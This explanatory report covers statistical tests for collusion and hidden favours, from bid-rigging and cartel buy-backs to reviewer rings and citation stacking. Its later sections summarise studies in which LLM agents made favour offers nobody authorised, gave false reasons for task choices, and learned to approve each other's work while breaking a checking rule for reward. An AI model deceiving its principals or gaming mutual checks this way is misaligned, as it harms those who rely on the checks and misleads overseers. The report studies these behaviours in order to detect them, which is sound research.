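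Villamil and Kertész also measured the share of each office's contested tenders in which a flagged loser bid against its usual winner. The share was 22 percent nationally. For the last period, they compared this measure with official investigations and charges involving ten offices.

| Official action | Share of tenders with a flagged pair, by office |
|---|---|
| Referred for suspected bid rigging | 58%, 57%, 27% |
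| Officials charged over alleged kickbacks | 15%, 9%, 5% |
| Contracts named in conflict-of-interest charges | 66%, 29%, 21%, 7% |
| 138 other offices with flagged pairs | 26% on average |

All ten offices had flagged pairs, but so did about three quarters of offices nationwide. The ten also held more tenders than average, which gave the test more chances to flag a pair.

The bid-rigging referrals are a better check because they concern the behaviour the test is meant to detect. Two of those three offices were among the twelve with the highest shares. Picking three offices at random from the 148 with flagged pairs would produce this result about 2 percent of the time. But three offices is a very small sample, and a referral does not prove bid-rigging. The low shares in the kickback cases do not count against the test, because an official can take a kickback without any firm losing on purpose.

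From 2023 to 2025, 22 percent of contracts with a flagged pair had a budget just below the limit above which a higher authority must approve the project, compared with 10 percent of contracts in offices with no flagged pairs. Somebody may have sized these projects to keep them under local control, which would require help from officials.

The test can easily miss other kinds of collusion. If three firms take turns winning three-bidder tenders, each wins a third of the time, which is the rate expected of honest firms. If firms stay out of each other's tenders, there are no shared tenders to count. Single-bidder tenders made up 32 percent of contracts in offices without flagged pairs, compared with 15 percent in offices with them, so the absence of flagged pairs does not show that firms competed.

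Multi-round auctions offer more evidence of abstention because the record shows when a firm could have undercut a rival but did not. Villamil and Kertész cite a study by Baránek, Musolff and Titl (2026), which found that bidders who repeatedly held back against particular competitors were much more likely to have links to sanctioned collusion.

### How the losers are repaid

A firm that loses an auction can be repaid with later contracts, as in rotation schemes. If it always loses to its partners, it must either be repaid another way, such as in cash or subcontracts, or share an owner with the winner.

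Villamil and Kertész found both patterns. Of the 1,979 bidders in flagged relationships, 855 appeared only as losers, 624 only as winners and 500 as both. Twenty-nine pairs were flagged in both directions within the same office. The two firms in one of these pairs both entered 145 tenders and won 67 and 64 of them, leaving 14 for other bidders. They had also bid jointly on two other contracts. The firms may have been exchanging wins, but two strong, equally matched firms could also produce these results.

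The order of the wins can help tell these apart. According to Villamil and Kertész, Ishii (2009) found signs of traded favours in Japanese procurement, where firms that had supported particular competitors with losing bids were later more likely to win when those competitors took part.

The prospect of future wins cannot explain why some of the permanent losers kept bidding. In the offices with the most interconnected networks of flagged firms, the flagged firms that appeared only as losers won an average of 3 percent of their bids in that office and 15 percent elsewhere. Seventy percent of them never won a contested tender in that office. Preparing a bid costs money, so they probably had some other reason to take part. A former senior official of the department, testifying as a state witness, said that losing contractors received payments known as *sahod*, the Filipino word for salary. The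 witness also said that some of the bidders were legitimate.

Firms with the same owners don't need to repay each other for losing a tender, because the same people profit whichever firm wins. Two of the firms in the data had founders from the same family. In one province, the first lost to the second in 28 of 36 shared tenders, then in 72 of 74 and finally in all 50, though they shared the wins in some other places. Under common ownership, the buyer still gets a false impression of competition, but an investigator will find no return favour, so it makes sense to check who owns the firms first.

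### Could the winner simply have lower costs?

The main weakness of the recurrent-loser test is its assumption that all bidders have an equal chance of winning. A firm with a quarry beside the road may honestly beat its rivals year after year. Suppose it wins 60 percent of three-bidder tenders. Over 60 tenders against the same rival, it will win about 36. If chances were equal, it would win about 20, and the probability of winning at least 36 would be about 0.00002. The test would therefore flag an honest firm, and a longer record makes this mistake more likely.

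Villamil and Kertész acknowledge this. They chose not to estimate each firm's strength from its past wins, because those wins may themselves result from collusion. That is reasonable for a screen, but the investigator still has to rule out lower costs by other means.

One test compares how often firm B wins when the suspected loser, firm A, takes part with how often B wins when A is absent. A low-cost firm should win often whoever else bids. If B wins 60 percent of tenders when A takes part but only 25 percent of similar tenders when A is absent, low costs are a poor explanation for the difference.

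Cost differences are also less able to explain why a firm changes roles. Villamil and Kertész found 431 firms that were recurrent winners in one market and recurrent losers in another market in the same region. But costs can vary within a region, and a mixed record in a single office is even weaker evidence of collusion. For example, one firm won 241 of the 376 tenders it shared with one rival and lost 172 of 198 to another. Three honest firms with low, medium and high costs could easily produce those results.

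If the buyer has kept the losing bids, comparing narrow winners and losers is a better test, because a cost advantage should not decide which of two nearly equal bids is lower. An investigator can also check whether the losing bids follow the bidders' costs. Kawai and colleagues describe a study of road paving by Porter and Zona (1993), in which the losing bids of suspected ring members did not respond to the bidders' workload or distance from the site, although genuine bids should respond to both.

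### Machine-learning screens

Machine learning can combine many of these measures. A program is trained on tenders that people have labelled as rigged or competitive, and learns which combinations of measures separate the two. Imhof and colleagues report that an early version classified 84 percent of tenders correctly when every bidder belonged to the cartel. Accuracy fell to between 61 and 77 percent when outsiders also bid, because their bids made the cartel's pattern harder to detect. A later method classified 95 percent of new tenders correctly in the country it was trained on, but 84 percent in a different country.

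Imhof and colleagues tried to improve on this with a graph neural network, a program that learns from the connections between cases as well as from the cases themselves. Here, tenders are connected if they have many of the same bidders. If firms A, B, C and D bid on one contract and A, B, C and E on another, three of the five firms bid on both, so the tenders' similarity is 0.6. The connection weakens as the time between the tenders grows. The program combines the spread and spacing of bids in each tender with those in connected tenders, so one unusual result in a long series matters less.

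They trained the network on all but one market and tested it on the one left out. With eight markets from Switzerland and the Japanese region of Okinawa, its average accuracy was 91 percent, compared with 76 percent for a combination of standard methods that looked at each tender separately. The next table shows the results after they added Brazil, Finland and Sweden. They never used the Ohio milk auctions for training. The last column shows the accuracy of giving every tender in a market the label that is more common there.

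| Market left out of training | Accuracy | Same label for every tender |
|---|---|---|
| Okinawa, average of four markets | 91% | 58% |
| Switzerland, average of four markets | 88% | 65% |
| Finland | 73% | 66% |
| Sweden | 71% | 56% |
| Brazil | 69% | 68% |
| Ohio school milk | 62% | 78% |

The network clearly works in Switzerland and Okinawa, but these are easier tests because the training data still included three other markets from the same place. The labels are also uncertain in three of the four Okinawan markets, since Japan's competition authority established collusion only for the largest contracts. Imhof and colleagues chose the settings that performed best on the markets left out of training, so the 91 percent is somewhat optimistic. Other settings gave averages from 79 to 90 percent.

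The results from Brazil, Finland and Sweden are a better guide to how the network would perform in a new country. In Brazil it did barely better than calling every tender competitive. In Finland it found 82 percent of the rigged tenders but also flagged 98 of the 310 competitive ones. That many false alarms would be a serious problem for an authority with few investigators, especially where collusion is rare.

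The network found only 44 of 200 cartel tenders in Ohio. Most of the tenders tested had just three bids, which leaves little spread or spacing to measure, and the dairies may have stayed out of each other's auctions. The comparison of narrow winners and losers found signs of this cartel because it also used information about incumbents. An investigator should therefore choose a test that suits the suspected strategy, even if a more complex program has higher average accuracy.

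### Cartels that adapt

Statistical screens can lead to successful prosecutions. Kawai and colleagues mention one such case, which Imhof and others (2018) describe. But firms that know about a test may be able to avoid it.

*Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) shows that in a cartel of road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino, the firms' costs and characteristics strongly predicted who won and how the bids ranked, as they would under honest competition. Common tests, which look for bids that move together or respond to costs in different ways, missed much of this cartel. A ring that picks its lowest-cost member to win and ranks the losing bids by cost leaves few of the usual signs, so passing a cost-based test is weak evidence of honesty.

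Kawai and Nakabayashi studied how firms bid after an intervention aimed at suspected bid rigging. The firms' new bids passed the test that their old bids had failed, but the evidence suggests that the firms went on colluding and had learned to hide it. Investigators should therefore save the bidding records before they contact any firm, and give more weight to bids made before the firms knew that anyone was checking.

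## Testing for favours in task handoffs and subcontracts

A firm that loses every tender to the same rival can still do well if the rival then hires it as a subcontractor. The bidding record will not show this, so an investigator has to find out who did the work, on what terms, and whether someone impartial would have chosen the same firm.

### How a handoff carries value

A task handoff is a favour when the receiver does better than it would have under an impartial assignment and the giver loses something as a result. The favour may be an attractive task, a higher price, an easier job or a more convenient date.

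Suppose firm A wins a road contract and needs somebody to paint the lines. Firms B and C could each do this at a cost of $90,000. C offers to do it for $100,000, the going rate, but A hires B for $120,000.

| | Fair assignment: C for $100,000 | Actual assignment: B for $120,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's spending | $100,000 | $120,000 | +$20,000 |
| B's profit | 0 | $30,000 | +$30,000 |
| C's profit | $10,000 | 0 | −$10,000 |

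B gains $30,000, but A pays only $20,000 of it. The other $10,000 is the profit C would have made, and an investigator who compares only prices will miss it. If B would have got the job anyway at the going rate, the favour is worth $20,000. The baseline therefore has to include both who would have done the work and what they would have charged.

A could also hire B instead of C at the going rate, which a price check would not flag. This would cost A nothing extra, so it is not strictly an implicit transfer, but B would gain $10,000 at C's expense, which could repay B for staying out of the auction.

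When every task pays the same, an agent can still transfer value by assigning easier tasks. If a dispatcher pays drivers $40 per delivery and gives a friend the 20-minute trips and everyone else the 40-minute ones, the friend earns $120 an hour and the others earn $60. Timing can also transfer value, since a job in January, when a crew would otherwise be idle, is worth more to the crew than the same job in June, when it would have to turn other work away.

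### Losing bidders who work for the winner

The OECD tells procurement officials to watch for winning bidders that subcontract work to losing ones. Its warning signs also include regular suppliers that fail to bid and then become subcontractors, and winners that turn down the contract and later work on it for someone else. In each case, a firm gives up a contract it might have had and gets work from the firm that benefits.

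But honest firms also hire the rivals they have beaten. Bouckaert and Van Moer (2021), in *Joint bidding and horizontal subcontracting*, point out that this can cut costs when the winner lacks capacity or its costs turn out higher than expected. Firms often bid long before the work starts, so they cannot know which of them will have a crew free by then.

These subcontracts can make firms bid less keenly even without an agreement, because the winner gives up the chance to be hired as a subcontractor. In Bouckaert and Van Moer's model, three firms bid for a contract and learn their costs afterwards. Suppose each has an even chance of a $160,000 overrun. A winner that faces an overrun hires a loser that does not. If only one loser can help, the two firms split the saving equally. If both losers can help, they compete until neither makes a profit. The amounts below are on top of ordinary costs,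 which are the same for all three firms.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Winner's expected overrun without subcontracting | $80,000 |
| Winner's expected overrun with subcontracting | $40,000 |
| Each loser's expected profit from subcontracts | $10,000 |
| Lowest bid worth making with subcontracting | $50,000 |

A firm would do better to lose than to win with a bid below $50,000, so all three bid $50,000, which is $10,000 more than the winner expects to spend. The buyer is still better off allowing subcontracts between bidders in this example, because it would pay $80,000 if it banned them.

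### Telling an efficient subcontract from a reward for losing

Marion (2015), in *Sourcing from the Enemy*, studied highway construction auctions in California, where the main contractors choose their subcontractors before the auction. A firm can therefore bid against a competitor that has already chosen it as a subcontractor. Each additional competitor that a firm subcontracted for raised its own bid by an estimated 1.4 percent, or $70,000 on a $5 million bid. However, winning bids were no higher or lower when there was more subcontracting between competitors.

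If these subcontracts were mainly rewards for losing, winning bids should have been higher where such subcontracts were common, but they were not. Marion concludes that the firms were probably trying to work more efficiently. That seems right for the market as a whole, but a small group of colluding firms might not show up in an average. Lower costs could also have offset weaker competition, leaving winning bids unchanged.

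Heavy subcontracting is not a reliable sign of collusion. Cesi and Lorusso (2019), in *Collusion in public procurement*, modelled firms that collude over repeated contracts and found that subcontracting a larger share of the work does not always make collusion more stable.

An investigator who suspects a particular pair of firms can ask more specific questions.

| Question | Efficient subcontract | Reward for losing |
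|---|---|---|
| How does the price compare with other quotes for the same work? | Similar | Often higher |
| Did the subcontractor have lower costs or a free crew? | Usually | Not necessarily |
| Does the winner hire this firm as often on similar jobs where the firm was never a likely bidder? | Yes | Less often |
| Did the subcontractor do the work? | Yes | Perhaps only part of it |

A firm tends to bid on jobs near its depot and is also a natural subcontractor there, so the comparison for the third question should use jobs at a similar distance and of a similar kind. A subcontract at a fair price can still be a favour, since the reward may be the job itself.

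Joint bids raise the same problem. The OECD lists joint bids by firms that used to bid separately as a warning sign of collusion, but in Bouckaert and Van Moer's model a joint bid can lower the price even when each member could have bid alone. Partners that can share the work depend less on the losing bidders, so they can bid lower. The other firms then expect to earn less from subcontracts and bid lower too. This holds if the partnership breaks up after losing. If the partners stay together as subcontractors, they can charge the winner more, which weakens competition. It therefore makes sense to check whether partners that lose a joint bid go on to subcontract together.

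### Purchases between cartel members

Firms can also compensate each other by trading goods. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how this worked in two cartels from the early 1990s. One sold lysine, an animal feed additive, and the other citric acid. In both, the five largest producers agreed on how much each could sell and reported their sales to a member every month.

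Under the lysine cartel's "guaranteed buy-ins" rule, a producer that sold more than its quota had to buy from producers that had sold less. The citric acid cartel had a similar "buy-back" rule, with the purchases made the following year. At a meeting in November 1991, its members calculated that Haarmann and Reimer needed to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland, and the purchase seems to have gone ahead.

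Suppose both firms can make citric acid for $1,000 a ton and the buyer pays $1,300. The buyer spends $300 a ton more than if it had made the acid itself, and the seller earns that $300. A purchase of 7,000 tons therefore transfers $2.1 million to the seller. The actual amount transferred is unknown, because Harrington and Skrzypacz found no record of the prices that cartel members charged each other.

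The transfers also discourage firms from undercutting each other. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, each firm pays the others a fixed amount for every unit it sells. With five firms and a payment of $80 a ton, a firm that takes a sale from a rival pays $80 and loses the $20 share it would have received from that rival. Each ton it takes this way therefore costs the firm $100 on top of production costs.

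A cartel member has a reason to hide sales. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors, and another producer, Cheil, said it had given the others misleading figures. The model discourages this by making the cartel more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. That threat works only if demand is fairly steady, since otherwise the cartel would keep collapsing over honest reports. In a simple version with five firms, average demand has to be more than 80 percent of its maximum.

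Producers in both markets commonly bought from each other anyway, so these purchases did not look suspicious. Earlier cartels could be more open. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 stated in writing that a country would pay $4 for every ton over its quota and receive $2 for every ton under it.

The amounts traded are better evidence of such a scheme than who bought from whom, because an honest firm that sells more than it expected may also run short and buy from a rival with stock left over. The citric acid cartel based its quotas on average sales over the previous three years, and an investigator can make the same calculation. If a firm that usually has 30 percent of a 200,000-ton market sells 33 percent one year, it is 6,000 tons over. A purchase of about 6,000 tons the next year, from a rival that fell short by about that much, is consistent with a buy-back. It is harder to explain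 innocently if the buyer had idle capacity of its own or paid more than the seller charged outsiders. One match could be a coincidence, so the investigator should check several years.

### Following a windfall

Sometimes an investigator cannot see the transactions. *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, 2000) presents a method that uses only firms' profits to estimate how much value moves between them, and applies it to Indian business groups, which are sets of companies under common control. People often accuse the owners of such groups of "tunnelling", or shifting money from companies where they are entitled to a small share of the profits to companies where they are entitled to a large one.

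Suppose an owner is entitled to 20 percent of company L's profits and 60 percent of company H's. A rise in world prices should bring L an extra 100 but does not affect H's industry. The owner could move half the gain to H by having L overpay H for supplies.

| | The gain stays in L | Half the gain moves to H |
|---|---|---|
| L's extra profit | 100 | 50 |
| H's extra profit | 0 | 50 |
| The owner's share | 20 | 40 |
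| Other shareholders' share | 80 | 60 |

An investigator can predict L's gain from how other companies in its industry did, then check how much of that gain appears in L's accounts and whether H's profit rises for no reason of its own. Here the investigator would estimate that 50 cents of each extra dollar moved from L to H. Bertrand and colleagues found a significant amount of tunnelling in the Indian data. Much of it ran through non-operating profit, meaning gains and losses from outside a company's main business, so an investigator who looked only at ordinary sales would have missed a lot.

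Siegel and Choudhury argue in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* (2012) that this method can give the wrong answer because companies respond differently to the same event. For example, a factory with spare machines keeps most of the profit from a rise in demand, while one that has to hire and retool keeps less. If group companies more often have to hire and retool, some of their profit will seem to have disappeared. When they allowed for differences in business strategy, the result for India reversed, and they concluded that the groups were not tunnelling on average.

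The method is still useful, but the dispute shows how much it depends on the predicted gain. Missing profit is weak evidence by itself, so an investigator should compare companies with similar costs and look for a matching gain in a partner that does not share the first company's customers or suppliers.

### Testing a log of task assignments

The same approach works for a log of tasks that agents hand to each other. The windfall can be a new client or a batch of easy tasks, as long as it comes from outside and reaches one agent first.

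1. For each task, record who assigned it, who received it, who else was available, when it was due and what it paid. Keep the refusals too, since turning down a good task can also be a favour.

2. Estimate each task's surplus, which is its pay minus the value of the time it should take. Use the typical time for similar tasks. With the receiver's own time, a fast worker would seem to get easy tasks.

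3. Compare what each agent gives a suspected partner with what it gives others. Then subtract any advantage that the partner also gets from other assigners, who may simply value its skill.

4. Find the windfalls, and see who benefits when the agent that received one passes work on.

5. Check whether the partner was better qualified or had more free time, and whether it did the work well.

6. Look for return favours by checking whether A gives B good tasks mainly after B has done the same for A.

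Here is an example of the third step. The figures are the average surplus per task, in dollars.

| | Tasks given to B | Tasks given to others |
|---|---|---|
| A assigns | 25 (40 tasks) | 10 (160 tasks) |
| Someone else assigns | 12 (100 tasks) | 10 (1,000 tasks) |

A gives B tasks worth $15 more on average than those it gives others. Other agents also give B tasks worth $2 more than those they give others, so $13 a task is unexplained, or $520 over 40 tasks. If the surplus on individual tasks has a standard deviation of $30, the margin of error is about ±$12 a task. An investigator who already suspected A and B would have reason to look closer, but a search through hundreds of pairs would turn up several results like this by chance.

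For the fourth step, suppose a new client brings A tasks with a total surplus of $1,000, and A passes on $400 worth. If A had assigned those tasks by who was free, B would have received $100 worth. If B gets $300 worth, the unexplained part is $200, or 20 cents per dollar of the new surplus. The result is more convincing if it recurs with other clients, because a single client might need something that only B can do.

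An organiser who controls the system can get a better baseline by assigning some tasks at random. This shows what each kind of task is worth when nobody chooses who gets it.

### Offers of favours between LLM agents

Some LLM agents offer each other favours over task assignments without being told to. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company where four employees let their personal agents divide up the work for a sprint, a short fixed period in a software team's schedule. Two of the employees were data scientists who each had to take a different task. One task meant working with a colleague whom both privately refused to work with because of repeated harassment. Their agents learned this from private messages, so nearly all of them tried to get the other task.

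Of the 180 agents that represented the data scientists, 31 offered the other employee a favour, such as reviewing work or handing over a project. None of the employees had authorised these promises. The rate varied widely between models. Eleven of the 20 agents running on Claude Opus 5 made an offer, compared with 9 of 20 on Qwen3.8 Flash and none on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Few agents made the favour conditional on the other employee taking the unwanted task. Claude Opus 5 mostly promised help regardless of who ended up with it. The offers had almost no effect. In only one run did an agent mention an offer as a reason for giving way, and most runs ended with nobody on the unwanted task.

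Taraz and colleagues then examined the reasoning behind Qwen3.8 Flash's offers in a larger set of 60 runs with 120 agents. They found 81 threads, each covering one favour an agent offered one colleague and any later mentions of it.

| Type of offer | Threads | What the agent's reasoning showed |
|---|---|---|
| Consolation | 24 | It refused the unwanted task and promised to help whoever took it |
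| Strategic | 23 | It worked out what it could offer to make the other side give way |
| Rhetorical | 20 | It wrote something like "I'll owe you" without having thought about a favour |
| Gratitude | 9 | It thanked a colleague who had already given way |
| Other | 5 | – |

Only the strategic offers, 28 percent of the total, were clear attempts to get a better task in return. Searching the messages for phrases like "I owe you" would pick up every type of offer without distinguishing between them. A model's written reasoning helps to separate them, but it doesn't always reflect what drives the model's behaviour, and many operators cannot read it.

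Agents' explanations for an assignment are also unreliable. Across the seven models whose reasoning was available, 135 agents tried to avoid the colleague, and 107 of them gave false or misleading reasons. Many claimed that their employee was well suited to the other task, although the employee had privately written the opposite. A log that records "better fit" as the reason for a handoff is therefore weak evidence that the handoff was impartial.

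A better check is to change who is involved and see whether the reason still matters. In a further test, another colleague asked for a meeting at the only time when the unwanted partner was free. When the employee wanted to avoid that partner, her agent cited the meeting to refuse the task in 28 of 70 runs. When she didn't want to avoid the partner, her agent took the task in all 62 runs, usually after moving or declining the meeting.

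Helpful acts between agents can be common even when nothing is promised in return. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) report that agents with separate tasks and no shared reward did one another favours in 58.8 percent of runs on their benchmark, FavorBench.

Evidence of an exchange of favours must include repayment, not just an offer or a helpful act. In the staffing experiment, the run ended half an hour after the deadline for dividing up the tasks, so no agent had to keep its promise. One agent promised access to meetings that its own employee did not attend. To test for an exchange, researchers would need to run several sprints with agents that remember the earlier ones, and make the giver sacrifice something for each favour. They could then replace the partner in half the runs. An agent should help its old partner more than a new one if it is repaying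 a favour, but treat both alike if it is simply helpful.

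## Testing for favours in shared work and mutual approval

Agents who share credit or approve each other's work can transfer value without handing over a task. Suppose A writes a report alone but lists B as co-author, and they split a $1,000 bonus. A has given B $500. An investigator can check the listed authors against the report's editing history, although a co-author who contributed only ideas may have made no edits.

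Approvals are harder to check and usually require less of the giver. Suppose A and B each submit a weak paper to a conference, with a 15 percent chance of acceptance. Each reviews the other's paper, and a kind review raises that chance to 35 percent. If acceptance is worth 100 to an author, each favour is worth 20 to the receiver, and other authors bear most of the loss because the conference has limited space. If the risk of exposure is equivalent to a loss of 1 for the reviewer, the favour formula gives a threshold for δ of only 0.05. Both favours also happen at the same conference, so neither reviewer has to wait long for the favour to be returned.

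### Reviewer rings at conferences

At large computer science conferences, many reviewers also submit papers, and they can bid for the papers they want to review. In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, Littman described how some of them exploit this by forming collusion rings. Members tell each other the titles of their anonymous papers, hide their conflicts of interest and bid to review each other's work, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They then write very positive reviews and may also lobby the senior reviewers. According to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’*, three conferences held in 2019 found evidence of such practices.

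A generous review does not stand out, because honest reviewers often disagree. Littman recalls that a 2014 conference sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and one committee rejected almost 60 percent of the papers that the other accepted.

In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether organisers could find a ring from the bids instead. They used two sets of bids that they assumed to be honest, one from a 2021 AI conference with 596 reviewers and a partly artificial one with 2,483. They picked reviewers at random to form a ring, added bids by these reviewers on each other's papers, and ran algorithms that look for groups whose members bid on each other's papers unusually often. They repeated this 50 times for each ring size and bidding density.

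Each algorithm's score was the number of people in both the ring and the group it flagged, divided by the number in either. If an algorithm flags ten people and five of them belong to a ring of ten, the score is 5/15, or 33 percent. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no algorithm averaged more than 31 percent. The algorithms scored much higher on some larger rings, such as those with 20 or more members who bid on most of each other's papers.

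| | 2021 conference | Partly artificial set |
|---|---|---|
| Ring's papers that reached another member, without detection | up to 30% | up to 24% |
| Members who had a paper reviewed by another member, without detection | up to 54% | up to 35% |

Honest reviewers in the same field also bid on each other's papers. The partly artificial set already contained many groups of four who had bid on all of each other's papers. A real ring may be even harder to find than these results suggest, because its members probably work in the same field, whereas Jecmen and colleagues chose members at random. However, the algorithms used only bids and authorship, and an organiser could also check whether a reviewer's bids match the reviewer's own research.

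That check would not help against a ring that targets only papers in its members' own field. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated such rings using LLM agents as reviewers, 100 artificial papers and a ten-point scale. The same conference was run with honest agents and with colluding agents. Collusion raised the share of targeted papers that reached a ring member from just under 30 percent to between 72 and 77 percent.

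In one test with 18 colluders, an algorithm that used all positive bids flagged 89 reviewers, including 16 of the colluders. Another used only the strongest bids and flagged about four reviewers, three of them colluders. An organiser who wants a short list for closer review would prefer the second algorithm, but it misses most of the colluders.

### Comparing reviews of the same paper

The scores may be more informative than the bids. In the simulation, ring members scored their partners' papers about two points higher than honest reviewers of the same papers did. Zhou and colleagues had instructed the agents to favour those papers, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real reviewers. Comparing scores for the same paper is still useful because it holds the paper's quality fixed.

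An investigator can calculate how far A's scores for B's papers exceed the other reviewers' scores, then subtract the same gap for other papers that A bid to review. This corrects for reviewers who are generous to everyone or who like the topics they bid on.

One review is not enough to show a favour. Suppose honest scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and two other people review each paper. The margin of error on A's gap for a single paper is about ±3.6 points, so a two-point gap could easily be chance. Pooling ten such reviews across a suspected ring reduces the margin to about ±1.1, plus a little for uncertainty in the baseline.

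An investigator can start by comparing the reviews from reciprocal assignments, in which two authors review each other's papers. In August 2026, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2026) told its members that it had evidence of people coordinating their bids outside the conference system. It banned reciprocal assignments between authors who had bid on each other's papers and said it would check the scores in any reciprocal pairs that remained.

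Pairs of reviewers assigned to each other's papers are weak evidence of collusion. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard assignment method would have created 950 such pairs for the previous year's conference, which had more than 22,000 papers. Some may have been collusive, but AAAI notes that reciprocal assignments also arise naturally in narrow fields. Three people can also collude without forming such a pair if A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A.

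### Journals that cite each other

Journals can do each other a similar favour through citations. A journal's impact factor is the number of citations it receives in a year to articles from the previous two years, divided by the number of those articles. If a journal published 100 such articles and they received 150 citations, its impact factor is 1.5. A partner journal can raise it to 2.0 by publishing one review article that cites 50 of them, and loses almost nothing by doing so.

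Journals in one field naturally cite each other a lot, so an investigator needs a baseline that allows for this. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, built one into a method called CIDRE:

1. Predict how often each journal should cite each other journal, given their sizes and fields.
2. Keep only the links with significantly more citations than predicted.
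3. Calculate what share of each journal's citations, given or received, runs along these links to or from other journals in the group.
4. Remove journals for which both shares are below 15 percent, recalculate, and repeat until no more drop out. The connected journals that remain form the suspicious groups.

Kojaku and colleagues applied CIDRE to 48,821 journals and found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019. The publisher of the main impact-factor ranking had suspended 22 groups of journals for excessive citations among their members. CIDRE found 12 of these, while standard methods for finding clusters in networks found none.

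Many of the other groups had a simpler explanation than a deal between editors. In more than half of those the publisher had not suspended, a large share of the citations came from a single paper or author. In one group, two crystallography journals cited the same paper 594 times in a year. The paper describes a common piece of software, and both journals required authors who used it to cite the paper.

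CIDRE did worse in a later test on openly available data, where it found none of 15 pairs that the publisher, now called Clarivate, had named between 2018 and 2023 (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026, *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*). It could not have found some of them because the data lacked the citing journal's references. But even with good data, it missed pairs in which a large journal had boosted a small one. In one pair, excessive citations made up 83 percent of the citations the small journal received but only 6 percent of those the large one gave. CIDRE therefore removed the large journal, which left the small one without a partner.

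Mohasel Arjomandi then looked only at the receiving journals and flagged any that received at least 50 citations, and at least 15 percent of its total, through excessive links. This caught 10 of the 28 journals (36 percent) that Clarivate had listed for such citations, compared with 7 percent of unlisted journals of similar size. It flagged about 1,000 journals in all, only about one in a hundred of which was on Clarivate's list. Clarivate may have missed some offenders, but a flag is still weak evidence of wrongdoing.

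A large journal that boosts a small one may get no citations back. The investigator should check whether the two have a common owner, as with firms that always lose tenders to the same rival. Mohasel Arjomandi found that the two journals had the same publisher in 19 percent of flagged pairs and 6 percent of similar unflagged pairs. It also helps to read the citing papers. In flagged pairs, they typically cited the receiving journal about twice each instead of 1.3 times, and their titles had less in common with the titles of the papers they cited.

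### Two LLM agents that check each other's work

Reviewers and editors can hide their motives, but researchers can rerun an experiment with LLM agents and change one condition at a time. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the game behind Cahyono's experiment, in which two agents check each other's work. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed it to last ten episodes, and the agents remember earlier ones.

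The rule requires an agent to have its partner's complete log before accepting the work. Logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long and messages carry only about 1,000, so no agent can accept without breaking the rule. Yet agents earn points when their verdict matches whether the work was correct. With Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues studied, about 87 percent of the work was correct, so "accept" earned 8.7 points on average and "reject" earned 1.3.

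Agents nearly always rejected at first and then learned to accept. Across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6 percent of runs. The rate per episode varied widely between models. On ten of the task sequences, both agents accepted without the log in 14 percent of episodes for Gemma 4 31B pairs and 85 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash pairs.

The agents' private notes show how this happened. After a correct rejection under the rule, an agent usually read that its verdict was wrong, and sometimes then wrote that it should be less strict. Among Qwen3.6 agents that were still rejecting, 64 percent accepted in the next episode after writing such a note, compared with 11 percent after other notes.

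While the reward lasts, each correct verdict benefits both agents, so they are not exchanging favours. They also approve faulty work, which harms whoever relies on the checks.

### Changing one condition at a time

To find out what keeps the behaviour going, Cahyono ran pairs of agents from three models until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved their history. He collected 45 histories, 15 per model, and resumed each under different conditions. Including controls and side tests, he did 1,325 runs. The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the complete log, usually over the five episodes after resuming.

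| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
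| New partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Two new agents, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only past messages deleted, no reward | 0% | 100% | 45% |

Stopping the reward had little effect on two of the models. GPT-6-Luna accepted less often after the notice, but the drop was not consistent across histories. A penalty worked well only for GPT-6-Luna, and only when a message explained it.

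Without a reward, a new partner never accepted, so the pair could not collude. While the reward continued, the new partner learned to accept. With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, this happened faster than between two new agents. Choosing a new partner from a different model did not prevent collusion, as 69 of 90 such pairs were colluding again within five episodes.

Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every history, but deleting part of the memory was less reliable. For DeepSeek, removing the past messages, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts made almost no difference.

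Cahyono also removed the original cause by letting the agents send complete logs, and made one agent's work faulty to see whether its partner still checked it. The partners accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces of work. This is encouraging, but it measures something different from the table because the agents could now both follow the rule and earn the reward.

These rates may overstate how persistent the behaviour is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. The type of task matters too. In a small test with database searches instead of code, GPT-6-Luna pairs almost stopped accepting once they knew the reward had ended, and accepted in only 1 of 25 episodes.

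### Replacing the partner to test for an exchange

An agent that accepts its partner's work in return for having its own accepted should stop when the partner gives nothing back. Cahyono's replacement runs test this. The table shows how often the remaining agent accepted work after the reward stopped.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside its old partner | 88% | 100% | 100% |
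| Beside a new partner that never accepted | 73% | 99% | 56% |

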